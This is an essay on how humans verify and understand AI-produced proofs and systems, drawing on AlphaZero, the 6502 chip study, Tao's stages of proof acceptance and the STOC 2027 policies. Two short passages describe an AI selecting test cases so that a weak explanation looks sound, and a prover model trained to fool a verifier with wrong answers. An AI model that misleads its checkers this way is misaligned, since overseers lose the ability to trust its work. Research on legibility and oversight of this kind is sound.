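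*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports that a research system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence, using a non-public Anthropic model, found a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The company gave the proof to four experts, who studied it with help from Anthropic's public models. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) organises the proof around four main steps and relates each to earlier work. It gives weaker numerical bounds than the AI obtained, to make the key ideas easier to see.

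Their exposition appeared within days of the announcement, but the work took longer. Aaronson (2026) says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the company had told him about the proof several weeks earlier. He had not yet understood it himself, and wrote that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture.

### What made these results tractable

All three results were small enough for one person to study as a whole, and their ideas were close to existing mathematics. Alon and colleagues trace the unit-distance proof to three earlier lines of work, two of them on unrelated problems. By Letovsky's measure, these proofs were short relative to the library number theorists had. The results were also famous, so people who had thought about the problems for years were eager to study the solutions.

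Mathematicians were slower to understand the proof about the six-dimensional sphere. In August Alpöge announced that this sphere has a "complex structure", a consistent way of labelling its points with complex numbers. Mathematicians had sought such a structure since 1947. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid found the nearly 100-page paper "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement, and Philip Engel of the University of Illinois wrote a note clarifying the argument. But in September Abouzaid said the work of digesting the proof had only just begun.

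OpenAI's release of 372 results on 6 October was even harder to absorb. A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of them settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, wrote that the proof felt like something by "someone who's on psychedelics", and complained that it named earlier work without discussing its relevance. The cases in which people quickly understood an AI's work are therefore a favourable sample.

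Mathematicians can also replace an awkward proof with a simpler proof of the same theorem and lose nothing, a freedom that operators often lack. An engineer repairing a particular control system needs to understand that system, and a simpler version may perform worse, as physicists found when they simplified the detector designs. Operators also have less time to work out what went wrong, because a failed power grid does damage every hour, while a delay in understanding a proof harms nobody.

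### Teaching people what a chess program knows

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether people can learn ideas that a machine found by itself. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself.

The researchers looked for concepts in the numbers that AlphaZero's network calculates as it evaluates a position. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected, and searched for patterns in these numbers that separated the two. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, and if the pattern was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

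Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated each concept. Next they studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and finally they tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than in the first set, though some improved much more than others.

This suggests that people can learn at least some ideas that no human had held. It is weaker evidence that they can learn most such ideas, because the researchers had already discarded any concept that a weaker program could not learn. The study had four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The test also measured prediction, and a grandmaster who finds the move may still be unable to say what the concept is. De Regt and others would not count that as scientific understanding.

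The grandmasters were also among the few people who could have taken part, because they had spent decades on the game. People still train to that level in chess, even though machines have beaten the best players since the 1990s. Scientists may not keep developing such expertise once machines surpass them, as Jeannot warned.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the opposite test. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied standard methods from brain research to a chip that engineers already understood completely, the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I computer and an Atari games console in the 1970s. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors running three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with the cells of a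 human brain.

They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Transistors needed for only one game belong to general-purpose parts, such as a circuit that adds numbers, that the game happened to rely on. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might instead conclude that a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* was the "Donkey Kong transistor".

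Other methods did little better. Some transistors switched on and off in step with the brightness of the most recent dot on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. One analysis picked out real features, including the chip's clock signal. But nothing Jonas and Kording tried revealed how the processor is organised into units that fetch instructions, store numbers and do arithmetic.

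The experiment shows that complete data is not enough, but it does not show that the chip was too hard to understand. Hobbyists had already worked out its circuits from photographs to make the simulation possible. They knew what to search for because they knew what logic gates and registers look like. Jonas and Kording also mostly watched the chip run games, whereas an engineer would start by feeding it simple inputs and following the signals.

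The result is less comforting for circuits designed by search. These methods missed the parts of the 6502 even though humans had designed it with separate parts, and a pixelated filter or Thompson's tone detector may have no such parts to find. Thompson and Layzell learned much more about the tone detector than Jonas and Kording's methods revealed about the 6502, but they invented a new experiment for each puzzle and left the central one unsolved.

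### From proof to textbook

Tao sets out what has to happen before a result becomes useful knowledge in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on his July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. He arrives at five stages:

1. **Generation.** A person or an AI finds a proof.
2. **Verification.** Referees or a proof assistant confirm that it is correct.
3. **Exposition.** Somebody writes it up so that others can follow it.
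4. **Digestion and acceptance.** Other mathematicians absorb the result and use it in their own work.
5. **Canonical theory.** Textbooks present it in its natural setting, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Before AI, mathematicians rarely needed to separate these stages, because someone who had struggled for years to find a proof usually understood it and could explain it. Tao forecast in August that proofs would accumulate faster than people could verify them, that verified proofs would accumulate faster than readable accounts of them, and that even published proofs would be too numerous to work into textbooks. He calls this a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance, though he notes that refereeing in mathematics was under strain before AI.

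Events that autumn largely proved him right. As a rough estimate, if explaining one important proof takes four specialists a month each, explaining OpenAI's 372 results would take 1,488 months of expert work, or 124 years. There are enough mathematicians to do this, but few of them could work on any one proof, and they would have to give up other research. Generating proofs is cheap by comparison. In a test that Tao cites, AI systems attempted ten new research problems at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each, and experts accepted at least one solution for seven of them.

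Most results may not be worth the effort of understanding them, and mathematicians have always left some proofs unread. Quanta Magazine quotes Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, on the growing number of AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages: "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it." Leaving a proof unread is harmless if nobody uses the result. It is riskier for a company to leave parts of an AI-designed system it depends on unexamined, because it can't choose which parts will fail.

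AI also speeds up some of the later stages. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the Jacobian counterexample and confirm several calculations, and Blanc and colleagues also used AI. Tao thinks that machines will get considerably better at exposition, but that the last stage, which he considers the most valuable, will benefit least because it requires broad agreement among people. Many applications become possible only once a theory is in textbook form, and AI systems themselves learned from such theories.

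### How long reading takes

Reading speed sets a lower limit on how long it takes to understand a large system line by line. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate for finding errors in code review. At that speed, reviewers still caught only a little more than half of the errors in the code.

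Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the original Lean proof of the hypothesis has 17.4 million lines. The compact rewrite has about 76,000. The table is based on a 40-hour week and 2,000 working hours a year.

| Lines an hour | 17.4 million lines | 76,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 years | 19 weeks |
| 200 | 43 years | 9½ weeks |
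| 300 | 29 years | 6 weeks |

These figures are only a guide, because Kemerer and Paulk studied short programs in ordinary programming languages. A dense line of Lean may take much longer to read, but machine-written code also contains a lot of repetition, which a reader can skim.

Forty-three people could read the long version between them in a year, but each would know little more than 2% of it, and they would still have to work out how the parts fit together. The rewrite cut the reading time by a factor of about 230, which no increase in staff or reading speed could plausibly match. It took five days, with AI doing much of the work. When a system is too long to read, people should therefore try to have it shortened before trying to read it faster.

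### Testing explanations written by AI

Tao warns that AI-written mathematics tends to dwell on trivial points and pass quickly over the most interesting ones. It can also be too polished. In a paper by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows the reader which parts were difficult. If an AI removes these signs, the text is hard to learn from even though it is easy to read.

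A reader can test an explanation by using it to predict something it doesn't mention. For a proof in Lean, they might remove one assumption, predict which step will fail, and run the checker. For a chip, they could predict whether a change will raise or lower its frequency, then simulate the change. If each prediction has two equally likely outcomes, someone guessing will get ten in a row right about once in a thousand attempts. The reader has to choose the cases, since an AI could choose ones that make a poor explanation look good.

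A harder test is rebuilding, in which the reader puts the explanation away and tries to reconstruct the proof or program from its main ideas. This also checks whether a reader who found the explanation clear actually understood it. A mild version of this test, the Explanation Gate, made beginners explain AI-written code before they could continue, which added about 17 minutes to a 48-minute job.

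### Making systems understandable from the start

Developers can also train an AI to produce work that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them.

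They then trained two models together. The smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The larger model, the prover, was rewarded sometimes for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and sometimes for wrong ones that fooled it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People also got better at judging the solutions the prover wrote when it was rewarded for correct ones, though being able to check a solution is less than understanding it. The prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. The problems were easy and had known answers, so it is unclear how large this loss would be for a chip or an operating system.

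Zhu and colleagues propose leaving the AI's methods alone and building human understanding alongside them. In one of their patterns, an AI repairs a fault in an online service and the company installs the repair at once. An engineer then reconstructs the fault in a separate copy of the system and tries out other repairs. This slows production very little, but urgent work can postpone the learning indefinitely. Zhu and colleagues therefore want somebody to be responsible for it, with a clear rule for when it is complete. The exercises also go out of date whenever the system changes.

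Another of their patterns keeps a simpler model next to the complex one, for people to question and experiment with. The complex system then doesn't have to give up performance to be understandable, but staff have to keep comparing the two and updating the simpler one. If the models drift apart, people may be confident in an understanding that no longer fits the complex system. A third pattern applies when one team hands a system over to another. The new team has to show that it can combine its members' knowledge to answer questions, and receiving the documents isn't enough. This test would have exposed the problem in Naur's group B, which had all the documentation for its compiler and still misunderstood the design. Zhu and colleagues work through two invented examples but have not tested the patterns in a real organisation.

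Academic institutions have begun to require explanations too. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference therefore adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. Authors may use AI, but each can submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names.

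Submissions roughly doubled despite the limit, from about 800 at each of the two previous meetings to 1,665 on the public list for 2027 as of November. At twenty minutes each, the videos would take one person about fourteen working weeks to watch. An author could also read out an AI-written script. A live talk with questions would be harder to fake but would take much more of the experts' time.

Tao's own rule is stricter. If authors can't show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on a result, he thinks they should not publish it, even if a computer has verified the proof. Applied to journals, this rule would cause some delay and direct effort towards explanation. It would do harm if it also kept people from posting unexplained proofs online. Specialists could explain much of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within two weeks because Alpöge had released all of its code before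 he fully understood it himself.
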